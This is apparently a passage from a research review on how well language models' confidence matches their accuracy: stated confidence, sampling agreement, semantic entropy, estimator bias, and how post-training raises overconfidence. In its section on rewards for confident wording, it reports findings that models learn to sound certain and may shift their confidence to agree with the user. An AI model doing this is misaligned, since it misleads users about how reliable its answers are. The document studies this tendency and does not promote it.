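Models can state higher confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own than when it appears to be the user's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) presented each of the four options in a multiple-choice question as either the model's answer or the user's, and asked the model for its confidence in each. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%. They added up to between 135% and 243% when the answer appeared to be the user's, and to between 198% and 315% when it appeared to be the model's own, which is an average of about 50% or more per option.

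This may help to explain the result on HaluEval. Michael and colleagues' prompt falsely told the models that they had written the supplied answers. On the multiple-choice sets, the researchers asked for the probabilities of all the options at once and told the models to make them add up to 1. Having to give each wrong option some probability makes it harder for a model to give the right one 100%, which may account for some of the underconfidence on SciQ and SAT-EN.

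### An internal estimate or a habit of writing

The better models clearly adjust their stated confidence to the question instead of repeating a stock phrase. Their stated confidence separates right from wrong answers on TriviaQA, and on LifeEval it had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability across the five reasoning models.

The round numbers resemble the way people write probabilities, and Xiong and colleagues suggested that models may copy human patterns of expressing confidence. The prompt can also supply a number. The ConfidenceBench prompt defined 25 as guessing at random among the options, and the models' confidences on the unknowable questions clustered around 25%. ffrench-Constant and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers may partly reflect instruction-following.

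*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced much of models' overconfidence to a small group of internal components that raise a model's stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. If the stated number reported the model's uncertainty about a fact, the components that produce it should instead overlap closely with those that retrieve the fact. Intervening on just ten components in the group substantially improved calibration. The study does not claim to have found the whole mechanism by which a model arrives at a confidence.

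For all three models, a probe trained on internal activations estimated the chance of a correct answer on TriviaQA better than the model's stated confidence did. For Olmo and Qwen3, the probe's Brier score was less than half that of the stated confidence. The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on graded answers, while the models had only a prompt. Still, the activations must contain information about correctness that the stated confidence leaves out. Most plausibly, the stated confidence partly reflects an internal signal of correctness, but a tendency to express high confidence raises it.

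## Measurements of agreement among repeated answers

Sampling confidence, the share of a model's repeated answers that agree in meaning with the chosen one, is available even for closed models.

### From ten answers to one confidence

Lamb and colleagues use the question "In a Shakespeare play, Launcelot Gobbo is whose servant?" as an illustration. Suppose a model answers it ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and writes "Shylock" four times, "Shylock in Merchant of Venice" three times, "Jessica" twice and "Antonio" once. A program groups the answers by meaning, so the two wordings of Shylock form one group of seven. This largest group supplies the final answer, Shylock, and its share of the samples, 0.7, is the confidence. Grouping by exact wording would have given 0.4.

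The share also depends on the sampling temperature. Suppose each name is a single token, and at temperature 1 "Shylock" has probability 0.7 and "Jessica" has probability 0.3. At temperature 0.5, the probability of "Shylock" rises to 0.84, and near temperature 0 almost every sample is "Shylock". Lamb and colleagues found poor calibration on TriviaQA and Natural Questions at both of the usual temperatures, 0.5 and 1.

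### Semantic entropy

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced a measure that uses the sizes of all the groups. Semantic entropy is

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_i p(C_i) \ln p(C_i)$$

where $p(C_i)$ is the probability of group $C_i$. It is 0 if all the answers agree and rises as they spread over more meanings. The original version computes $p(C_i)$ from token probabilities, and a later "discrete" version uses each group's share of the samples. For the Gobbo question, the discrete version gives 0.80. Treating the two wordings of Shylock as different answers would raise it to 1.28.

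Unlike the share of the largest group, entropy reflects how the remaining answers are spread. The largest share is 0.7 whether the three answers other than Shylock all name Jessica or name three different people, but the entropy is 0.61 in the first case and 0.94 in the second. If all wrong answers do equal harm, as Estienne and colleagues assume, only the probability of the chosen answer should matter. Entropy could still predict errors better in practice if scattered answers are a sign of guessing.

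Entropy, however, is not a confidence score. With ten samples, the discrete version ranges from 0 to 2.30, and a value of 0.80 doesn't correspond to any expected accuracy, so studies evaluate entropy by AUROC. Entropy is also computed for each question rather than each answer, so the Gobbo question has an entropy of 0.80 whether the model's final answer is Shylock or Jessica.

Kuhn and colleagues also preferred AUROC because a Brier score would require the exact probability of a meaning. Later studies estimate that probability as the share of sampled answers with that meaning, and use the estimate to measure calibration.

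In the main test, Meta's 30-billion-parameter OPT model answered 8,000 TriviaQA questions and got 50.6% right. Semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.83. Ten sampled answers to a question had an average of 1.89 different meanings when the model was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Counting the meanings alone gave an AUROC of 0.79, so the count captures much of the useful information.

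In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) tested six open-weight models on five question sets, including TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They drew ten samples per question without giving the models any passages. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings and 0.698 for P(True). The discrete version of semantic entropy did about as well as the original.

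Farquhar and colleagues graded a separate answer generated at a temperature close to 0. Lamb and colleagues instead graded an answer from the most confident group. For Qwen on TriviaQA, with group shares at temperature 1, this raised the AUROC of the entropy from 0.755 to 0.766.

### Answer frequency on SimpleQA

Wei and colleagues used SimpleQA to test the same four models whose stated confidence they had measured. They asked each question 100 times at temperature 1, grouped identical strings, and kept only the most frequent answer to each question. They then sorted these answers by frequency into 30 bins of equal size.

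All four models were more accurate on answers they gave more often. For o1-preview, the frequency of an answer roughly equaled its accuracy, but the model's stated confidence was well above its accuracy. Theories of pretraining offer one reason to expect frequency to match accuracy, although o1-preview had also been post-trained. Measured by either frequency or stated confidence, o1-preview and GPT-4o were better calibrated than their "mini" versions.

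String matching may have made calibration look better than it is in these results. About a third of SimpleQA's answers are dates, and string matching counts "October 23, 2018" and "23 October 2018" as different answers. Splitting the most common answer into two groups lowers its measured frequency, which can hide overconfidence. The effect may be small if a model keeps to one date format, but grouping answers by meaning would be a fairer test.

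### Why small samples exaggerate agreement

Suppose a question has ten equally likely answers, each with probability 0.1, and a researcher draws ten samples. The chance that all ten are different is

$$\frac{10!}{10^{10}} \approx 0.0004$$

In every other case, some answer appears at least twice, so the largest share is at least 0.2. On average, the largest share is about 0.27. If one of the ten answers is correct, the chosen answer is right one time in ten, so a perfectly calibrated model appears overconfident by about 0.17.

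The bias arises because the same samples are used both to choose the answer and to measure its share. An answer that comes up more often than its probability warrants is more likely to be chosen. The bias is largest when the leading answers are about equally likely and almost disappears when one answer dominates. It shrinks slowly as the number of samples grows. With two equally likely answers and 50 samples, the largest share still averages 0.56, although each answer's true probability is 0.50.

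Small samples also make semantic entropy too low, because they miss some of the possible meanings. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed this for the discrete version at the usual sample size of ten. They adjusted the entropy estimate with a method from ecology that estimates the number of unseen species partly from the number seen only once. The adjusted entropy had a smaller squared error than the ordinary one in all 20 combinations of model and question set. The true entropy is unknown, so they measured these errors against an estimate based on 100 samples and the models' token probabilities. *SENECA* (2026) notes that unbiased estimators of this kind of entropy do not exist in general, so no correction can remove the bias entirely.

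Lamb and colleagues varied the number of samples per question from 5 to 25 for a Llama model on Natural Questions. Calibration improved with more samples, but the gains levelled off beyond about ten. AUROC hardly changed, so five samples may be enough to rank answers, even if the share of samples that agree on an answer is a poor estimate of the probability that it is correct.

### Sem-ECE

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, address the bias directly. They define a model's true sampling confidence as the probability of its most likely meaning, and they estimate this in two ways. Sem₁ is the usual share of the largest group. Sem₂ uses one set of samples to choose the answer and a separate set to measure its share:

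$$\hat{c}_1 = \max_k \hat{\pi}_N(k), \qquad \hat{c}_2 = \hat{\pi}_E(\hat{z}_N)$$

Here $\hat{\pi}_N(k)$ is the share of meaning $k$ in the first set $N$, $\hat{z}_N$ is the most frequent meaning in that set, and $\hat{\pi}_E(k)$ is the share of meaning $k$ in the second set $E$. If seven of the first ten samples and six of the next ten answer "Shylock", Sem₁ is 0.7 and Sem₂ is 0.6. With ten equally likely answers, the expected value of Sem₂ is 0.1.

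Wang and colleagues prove that Sem₁ is too high on average. Sem₂ is an unbiased estimate of the chosen answer's probability, but the first set sometimes chooses an answer that isn't the model's most likely one, so Sem₂ is on average too low as an estimate of the highest probability. Both biases vanish as the samples increase. The chance that $n$ samples choose the wrong meaning is at most

$$(K-1)\exp\left(-\frac{n\Delta^2}{2p}\right)$$

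where $K$ is the number of meanings, $\Delta$ is the difference between the two highest probabilities and $p$ is their sum. For probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and 50 samples, the bound is about 0.002. If the top two are nearly tied, the bound is useless and the biases shrink only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

They also show that if a model is overconfident on questions with close leading answers, Sem₂ gives a lower ECE than Sem₁ on those questions, though the lower ECE is not always more accurate. With 50 samples, Sem₂ comes closer to the ECE that unlimited samples would give only if the two leading probabilities differ by less than about 0.09. For differences between about 0.09 and 0.2, Sem₂ underestimates that ECE by more than Sem₁ overestimates it. For larger differences, the two methods give nearly the same ECE. Separately, a user who sees only the chosen answer has reason to prefer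 Sem₂ because it is an unbiased estimate of that answer's probability.

The experiments used 50 responses per question from five commercial models. GPT-5.4 grouped the responses by meaning. Sem₁ used all 50, and Sem₂ averaged over ten random splits of them into halves of 25. The table shows accuracy and the ECE for each source of confidence.

| Question set | Model | Accuracy | Stated | Sem₁ | Sem₂ |
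|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.515 | 0.198 | 0.179 |
| SimpleQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.203 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| SimpleQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.377 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| SimpleQA | Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 0.606 | 0.365 | 0.349 |
| SimpleQA | Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.602 | 0.522 | 0.512 |
| PopQA | GPT-5.4 | 39.9% | 0.376 | 0.272 | 0.261 |
| PopQA | Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.5% | 0.277 | 0.397 | 0.389 |
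| PopQA | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 50.8% | 0.459 | 0.313 | 0.307 |
| PopQA | Grok 4.20 | 40.9% | 0.431 | 0.313 | 0.302 |
| PopQA | Mistral Large | 38.9% | 0.472 | 0.480 | 0.474 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.4 | 10.1% | 0.680 | 0.470 | 0.452 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.5% | 0.456 | 0.457 | 0.440 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 15.1% | 0.792 | 0.536 | 0.523 |
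| Humanity's Last Exam | Grok 4.20 | 6.9% | 0.732 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Mistral Large | 5.3% | 0.814 | 0.687 | 0.675 |

Sem₂ has the lowest ECE in 12 of the 15 rows, and stated confidence has the lowest in the other three. Sem₂ has a lower ECE than Sem₁ in every row, but only by 0.006 to 0.020, far less than the differences between models. These models are overconfident and Sem₂ tends to be lower than Sem₁, so its lower ECE is expected from the theory and is not separate evidence that Sem₂ measures confidence more accurately.

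Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest exception to the advantage of sampling over stated confidence. On SimpleQA, its largest group of matching answers contained 83.5% of the samples on average, but only 48.2% of its answers were right. The difference, 0.353, equals its Sem₁ error, so essentially all of that error is overconfidence. Its stated confidence was much closer to its accuracy.

The comparison may be somewhat unfair to stated confidence. Wang and colleagues averaged the percentages from all 50 responses, including those that gave a different answer from the chosen one. They also counted any response without a readable percentage as 100% confident, which would penalise a model that often didn't follow the format. They report only ECE, so the table doesn't show which source better separates right answers from wrong ones.

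GPT-5.4's error of almost 0.2 on SimpleQA also contrasts with the close match between confidence and accuracy that Wei and colleagues found for o1-preview. Both the models and the methods for grouping answers differ. A judge that merges different wordings produces larger groups and higher confidences than string matching does.

### Grouping errors and cost

Kuhn and colleagues put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. They attached the question to each answer, because "Paris" alone is not a statement and implies nothing. They used a small language model trained to recognise implication to compare the answers. In a manual check of 300 generated answers, the model was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA.

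Some errors come from deciding how precise an answer needs to be. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model gave the launch date of BSkyB's digital service as "1 October 1998" in some samples and "1998" in others. The full date implies the year but not the reverse, so the program put the answers in two groups and the entropy was high, even though the answers were compatible. If six of ten samples gave the date and four gave the year, the sampling confidence would be 0.6 instead of 1. Merging answers that differ in meaning raises confidence.

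Repeated sampling also takes a lot of computation. Sampling 100 answers to each of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA produces 432,600 responses per model. Grouping ten answers to one question by meaning can require up to 45 comparisons, although comparing each new answer with one member of each group usually takes fewer. Kuhn and colleagues considered this computation small compared with generating the answers, but the grouping for *SENECA* took about three days on an ordinary processor. Some researchers have trained models to predict their own consistency, which would avoid the repeated sampling.

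### Errors that a model repeats

If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, its sampling confidence is 1, and more samples or better grouping cannot reveal the mistake. Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy for a different kind of error, in which the answer changes arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, when asked for the target of the drug sotorasib, a model may sometimes answer KRAS G12C, which is correct, and sometimes KRAS G12D.

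Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted self-consistent errors, which they defined as cases where 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all had the same meaning as the model's wrong main answer. They tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on TriviaQA and the science questions in SciQ. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly, so these made up a larger share of the larger models' errors.

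On TriviaQA, semantic entropy separated correct answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.92 across four models. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.44 to 0.52, which is about chance. This nearly follows from the definition, since the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. P(True) and a probe trained on each model's internal activations did better on the same errors, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.75 and 0.79 to 0.86 respectively. Both methods did worse on these errors than on inconsistent ones, but they detected some that agreement missed.

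A second model can help detect self-consistent errors, because different models often repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model process the first one's answer and trained another probe on the second model's activations. For Qwen2.5-14B on TriviaQA, combining the two probes raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors from 0.85 to 0.93. The method requires graded answers for training and access to both models' activations, so outside researchers can't use it on a closed model.

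## Pretraining and post-training: theory and before-and-after comparisons

Pretraining never directly rewards a model for judging its own answers, yet the sampling confidence of base models is usually close to their accuracy on trivia questions. Post-training tends to raise confidence above accuracy, by an amount that depends on the training method and the kind of confidence.

### Why text prediction can produce calibration

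During pretraining, a model receives a penalty for each token of its training text, equal to the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. The average penalty is the cross-entropy loss. For an answer $y$ to a question $x$, the penalties add up to

$$-\ln p(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Like the Brier score, this is a strictly proper scoring rule, so the expected penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the true ones. Suppose a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.7 on a large group of questions, but that answer follows only 60% of the time in the text. If we treat all other answers as a single alternative, the expected penalty is

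$$0.6\,(-\ln 0.7) + 0.4\,(-\ln 0.3) \approx 0.696$$

Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the penalty to 0.673.

A proper scoring rule guarantees calibration only for a perfect predictor, and real models are far from perfect. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) relies on the weaker condition that no simple adjustment to the model would reduce its loss. In the example, the adjustment is to output 0.6 wherever the model now outputs 0.7. If that error remained after pretraining, the loss could still be easily reduced.

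Image classifiers also train on cross-entropy, yet the modern networks that Guo and colleagues tested were overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to when training stops. Classifier developers care about accuracy and often keep training after the loss on new examples has begun to rise, while language model developers watch that loss closely and stop before it rises.

### From tokens to meanings

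The argument so far covers only the next token. A calibrated probability for "Tig" doesn't obviously lead to a calibrated probability for every answer that means the Tigris. Nakkiran and colleagues argue from the first to the second in three steps, but they fully prove only the first step.

They start by grouping all possible answers to a question by meaning. The model's confidence $c$ is the total probability of the largest group, and its answer counts as correct if that group matches the reference answer. Now take all the questions on which the model has confidence $c$, and let $a$ be its accuracy on them. Multiply the probability of every string in the largest group by $e^{\tau}$, then rescale so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The expected loss changes by

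$$\Delta L(\tau) = \ln\left(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}\right) - a\,\tau$$

The slope of this curve at $\tau = 0$ is $c - a$. An overconfident model can therefore reduce its loss by making the largest group less likely, and an underconfident model can do so by making it more likely. If $c = a$, no change helps. For $c = 0.7$ and $a = 0.6$, the best multiplier is about 0.64, which lowers the confidence to 0.6. Nakkiran and colleagues prove the general result that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.

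The second step is to assume that pretraining has already made every such adjustment that is easy for the model to learn. Earlier theoretical work supports a weaker version of this assumption.

The third step concerns which adjustments are easy. A model generates one token at a time, so to make "Paris" answers less likely overall, it has to start by changing the probabilities of its first token. This requires estimating how likely its answer is to end up meaning Paris. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that if the model can easily compute this estimate at every point in the answer, a small addition to the network can make the adjustment. For their experiments, they simplify the condition and test whether the model can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, which doesn't require knowing which answer is right.

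They therefore claim that a model trained with cross-entropy will be calibrated over meanings if it can predict its own distribution of answers and the questions resemble its training data. TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, does not meet the second condition, so poor calibration on it would not count against the theory.

### Three predictions and their tests

The first prediction is that base models that answer directly will be calibrated over meanings. The second is that reinforcement learning, which trains a model to earn rewards, can break this calibration because it doesn't minimise cross-entropy. Nakkiran and colleagues apply the same reasoning to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The third prediction is that chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, can break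 calibration because the model often can't predict its answer before reasoning. The theory allows for miscalibration in the cases covered by the second and third predictions but doesn't require it.

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 tests on Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They used TriviaQA, SimpleQA and two sets of maths problems (GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct-2). For each question, they put five worked examples in the prompt and drew 50 answers at temperature 1. On the two factual sets, another language model grouped the answers by meaning. They measured calibration with a smoothed version of ECE.

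Nearly all the base models, including models with fewer than a billion parameters, were well calibrated on both the factual and the maths questions when they answered in a phrase or a full sentence. SimpleQA is a demanding test of the prediction because a model that rarely knows the answer must spread its samples over many different answers to stay calibrated. The researchers used the same 50 samples to choose each answer and to measure its share, which introduces the upward bias that Wang and colleagues analysed. Some of the base models that look calibrated may therefore be slightly underconfident.

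Many of the post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. The cleanest comparison used three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on example responses with cross-entropy, the same loss used in pretraining. The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated, as predicted. This comparison covers only one model family.

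Researchers tested the third prediction only on maths, so the results are weak evidence about trivia. Base models that reasoned step by step were underconfident. For example, if 30 out of 50 solutions to every problem reach the right answer and the other 20 reach various wrong answers, the most common answer is always right but its confidence is only 0.6. The same base models were calibrated on the same maths sets when they answered immediately, so maths was not the cause of the underconfidence. Post-trained models that reasoned first were underconfident on GSM8K and overconfident on OpenMathInstruct-2.

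On OpenMathInstruct-2, calibration errors ranged from about 0.02 to about 0.95 across combinations of model version (base or post-trained) and response style. There were six combinations for each of three Qwen3 models, which had 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters.

Nakkiran and colleagues also tested the condition behind the theory. For five Qwen2.5 base models, each answering GSM8K questions in three response styles, they trained a small add-on to predict the model's final answers directly from the question. The original model was well calibrated where the add-on predicted its answers well. The add-on predicted worst for the chain-of-thought cases and for the smallest model when it answered in sentences, and calibration was poor in those cases too. These results support the theory, but they cover only 15 combinations of model and response style, all from one model family and one set of maths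 problems. They don't rule out other explanations, including the simpler one that harder tasks both make answers harder to predict and worsen calibration.

*Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) reports that, after supervised fine-tuning on long solutions to maths problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct predicted a problem's difficulty barely better than chance before it started to reason, with an average AUROC of 0.526. This fits the idea that models can't predict the outcome of long reasoning.

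### Before-and-after comparisons on multiple-choice questions

The best-known before-and-after comparison is a pair of calibration charts in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023). They cover part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test with four options per question in 57 subjects. The base model was well calibrated, and the post-trained model was much less so.

Kadavath and colleagues had already found something similar at Anthropic. A model they tested looked very miscalibrated after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the first model is trained to produce responses that the second scores highly. Dividing the tested model's raw scores by a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed its calibration on three evaluations. They present this as a quick experiment among their multiple-choice and true-or-false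 tests, and warn that more intensive training could distort confidence in ways that adjusting the temperature can't fix.

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* gives the most detailed figures. It compares the base and post-trained versions of six Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models on MMLU. The table shows their average ECE for four kinds of confidence, with the post-trained models in their usual chat format. The ECE calculation covers all four options for each question, including those the model would not choose.

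| Confidence | Base models | Post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| P(True) | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated, as a percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated, in words | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Calibration worsened for every kind of confidence, while average accuracy rose by nearly five percentage points. To separate the effect of training from that of the chat format, the researchers also tested the post-trained models with the base models' plain prompt. Post-training alone added 0.13 to the ECE of the answer probabilities, and the chat format added another 0.03. The increase varied widely between models and was 0.05 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama but 0.36 for the smallest Gemma. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also found that Llama-3.1-8B was well calibrated on MMLU before post-training and overconfident afterwards.

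These results may not hold for open-domain questions. An answer on MMLU is a single letter, so the model can't divide its probability among different wordings or raise the average probability by writing a longer sentence. The model also sees the possible answers in the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense accordingly claim only that base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice tasks. The evidence for open-domain questions comes mainly from the sampling tests of Nakkiran and colleagues.

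### Answer probabilities on PopQA and TriviaQA

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared base and post-trained versions of five models on about 22,000 questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, using the length-corrected answer probability as the confidence. The table gives each result before and after post-training. The last column shows what share of the answers with a confidence of at least 0.95 were wrong, calculated from the published counts.

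| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Near-certain answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52.3% → 41.6% | 0.097 → 0.378 | 3.9% → 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 45.9% → 37.9% | 0.042 → 0.400 | 2.6% → 25.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.3% → 45.6% | 0.018 → 0.262 | 2.6% → 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 57.7% → 47.6% | 0.017 → 0.264 | 3.2% → 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.0% → 43.4% | 0.066 → 0.371 | 3.7% → 23.5% |

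A calibrated model gets at most about 5% of its near-certain answers wrong. All five base models met this standard, but none of the post-trained models did. Huang and colleagues emphasise that the number of near-certain errors rose 10- to 35-fold after post-training. That figure exaggerates the loss of reliability, because the post-trained models also gave two to four times as many near-certain answers, most of them correct. The share of near-certain answers that were wrong rose three- to tenfold.

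Accuracy fell in every pair, which accounts for part of the rise in ECE. The Llama base model had an average confidence of about 0.55, close to its accuracy. If all the calibration error of the post-trained version is overconfidence, its average confidence was about 0.72, so confidence rose by about 16 points while accuracy fell by 10. Some of the fall in accuracy may come from the prompts, since those for the base models included worked examples and those for the post-trained models used their chat format.

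The length correction may also have inflated the post-trained models' confidence, because predictable words raise the result. If a model gives a one-token name a probability of 0.5 and writes only the name, its confidence is 0.5. If it puts the name in a 14-token sentence and every other token has probability 1, its confidence is $0.5^{1/14}$, or about 0.95. Assistants often answer in sentences, so they could pass the near-certain threshold without giving the name itself a higher probability.

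In a second experiment relevant to this possibility, Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the same plain prompts as their base versions and again counted wrong answers given with near-certainty.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

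With the plain prompt, the post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many near-certain errors as the base models, so training had changed their probabilities. Removing the chat format eliminated 49% of the increase for Mistral, 66% for Qwen and 85% for Llama. The format therefore accounts for most of the increase in Qwen and Llama, although Huang and colleagues conclude that the change in probabilities accounts for most of the overconfidence. On MMLU, where every answer is one letter, the chat format had a small effect. Longer answers could explain the difference, but so could a more confident manner in conversation. The counts warrant some caution because Qwen3-8B made 1,768 near-certain errors in the first experiment and 924 in the second, both in its chat format.

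### Changes in wording, sampling and prose

Post-training can independently change a model's answer probabilities, its sampling confidence and the confidence expressed in its prose, although researchers often describe these changes as a single loss of calibration.

Suppose a base model gives "Tigris" a probability of 0.4, "the Tigris" 0.3 and "Euphrates" 0.3. Post-training then teaches it a standard style, so that it writes "the Tigris" with probability 0.7 and "the Euphrates" with 0.3. The probability of its most likely answer has risen from 0.4 to 0.7, but it names the Tigris in seven out of ten samples both before and after post-training. Its sampling confidence rises only if it names the Tigris more often. It may also begin to write "It's definitely the Tigris" without changing how often it names each river.

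The best evidence on sampling confidence is Nakkiran and colleagues' comparison of Mistral-7B versions, because it groups answers by meaning and so removes differences in style. Huang and colleagues drew ten more answers to the questions behind the near-certain errors, and post-trained models repeated the same wrong name in 68% of cases. They also report that semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in post-trained ones. The 0.51 figure is surprisingly low, since Lamb and colleagues measured 0.76 for a post-trained Qwen model on TriviaQA. The drop to chance level may therefore apply only to near-certain answers.

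Post-training doesn't ruin sampling confidence in every model, as the SimpleQA results for o1-preview show. The theory permits such exceptions but doesn't explain them.

Stated confidence was already poorly calibrated in the base models on MMLU, with an ECE of 0.39 for percentages. Cross-entropy training gives less reason to expect calibration from stated confidence than from answer probabilities, because ordinary text seldom pairs an answer with a percentage that someone has checked. Post-training made the calibration of stated confidence worse on MMLU, but Tian and colleagues found on TriviaQA that an assistant's stated confidence can still be better calibrated than its answer probability. On MMLU, the answer probability was better calibrated, perhaps because the researchers also asked the models to rate the three wrong options for each question. None of these comparisons measured how assertive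 the models' ordinary prose was before and after post-training.

### Rewards for confident wording

One proposed cause of overconfidence is that preference training teaches models to sound certain by rewarding a confident tone. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites work by Leng and colleagues, who found that the reward models used in RLHF often give higher scores to highly confident responses, whether or not they are correct.

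This explains confident prose and high stated percentages better than it explains sampling confidence. Rewarding a model for saying "definitely" does not directly train it to answer "the Tigris" in nine samples out of ten instead of seven. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense suggest that RLHF can also make models adjust their confidence to agree with the user, which could make them overconfident or underconfident depending on what the user believes.

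### Rewards for correct answers

Reinforcement learning can also reward a model only for correct answers, with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This seems harmless, but it encourages a model to stop varying its answers. If answer $k$ has a probability $\pi_k$ of being correct and the model gives it a share $q_k$ of its samples, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = \sum_k q_k\,\pi_k$$

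Suppose a model's first choice is right 70% of the time and its second choice 30%, on questions it can't tell apart, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the model samples the two answers with those probabilities, its average reward is 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. If it always gives its first choice, its average reward is 0.70. Cross-entropy would therefore keep the sampling probabilities at 70% and 30%, whereas the reward favours 100% and 0%. With the latter, the model's sampling confidence in its first choice is 1, although that choice is still right only 70% of the time.

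*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that this kind of training can lead a model to place most of its probability on a single output. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) measured this trend in Qwen3-8B during training on maths problems with rewards for correctness. On a 2024 maths competition, the model's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance of its confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. Accuracy also improved, but the model became too confident even in wrong answers. This experiment does not show that training on maths has the same effect on trivia answers.

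*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found that the main change after more of this training was that models attempted far more factual questions. A reward that treats "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer encourages guessing. To keep the extra guesses from distorting the comparison, the researchers calculated ECE only on questions that both models had attempted.

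Training with correctness rewards doesn't fix stated confidence either. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that stated confidence was miscalibrated on mathematical and general reasoning tests both before and after this training. The reward depends only on the answer, so the model isn't rewarded for stating a more accurate percentage.

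### Sharpened probabilities

Sharpening raises the probability of the most likely outputs and lowers that of the rest. Both preference rewards and correctness rewards can produce it. If training raised every probability to the power 2.5 and rescaled the results, two answers with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 would move to 0.97 and 0.03. A temperature of 2.5 would then restore the original values exactly, which would explain how Kadavath and colleagues repaired calibration. They suggest that reinforcement learning concentrates a model's predictions on the behaviours that earn the most reward.

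Sharpening is probably not so uniform in general. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* that a temperature fitted to one dataset often works poorly on another. Their experiments can't show how common overconfidence is among post-trained models, because the researchers chose four models partly for their poor calibration.

Huang and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why DPO might sharpen probabilities. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which training has increased the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. With a fixed constant $\beta$ and the logistic function $\sigma$, the loss for the pair and its slope are

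$$L = -\ln \sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \frac{dL}{d\Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

The slope is negative for every finite $\Delta$, so a larger gap always reduces the loss. Huang and colleagues argue that a model that hasn't learned the relevant fact can still widen the gap by increasing its confidence in the preferred wording.

The pressure fades quickly, however, and at $\beta\Delta = 5$ the slope is less than 1% of $\beta$. It also depends on the preferences being consistent. If people choose the first of two responses in 70% of comparisons, the loss is lowest at $\beta\Delta = \ln(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85, so training doesn't push the gap beyond that point. Cross-entropy has a similar weakness, since training repeatedly on a single answer pushes its probability towards 1. The formula therefore shows how DPO can cause overconfidence, especially if the model sees the same pairs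 many times, but not that it always will.

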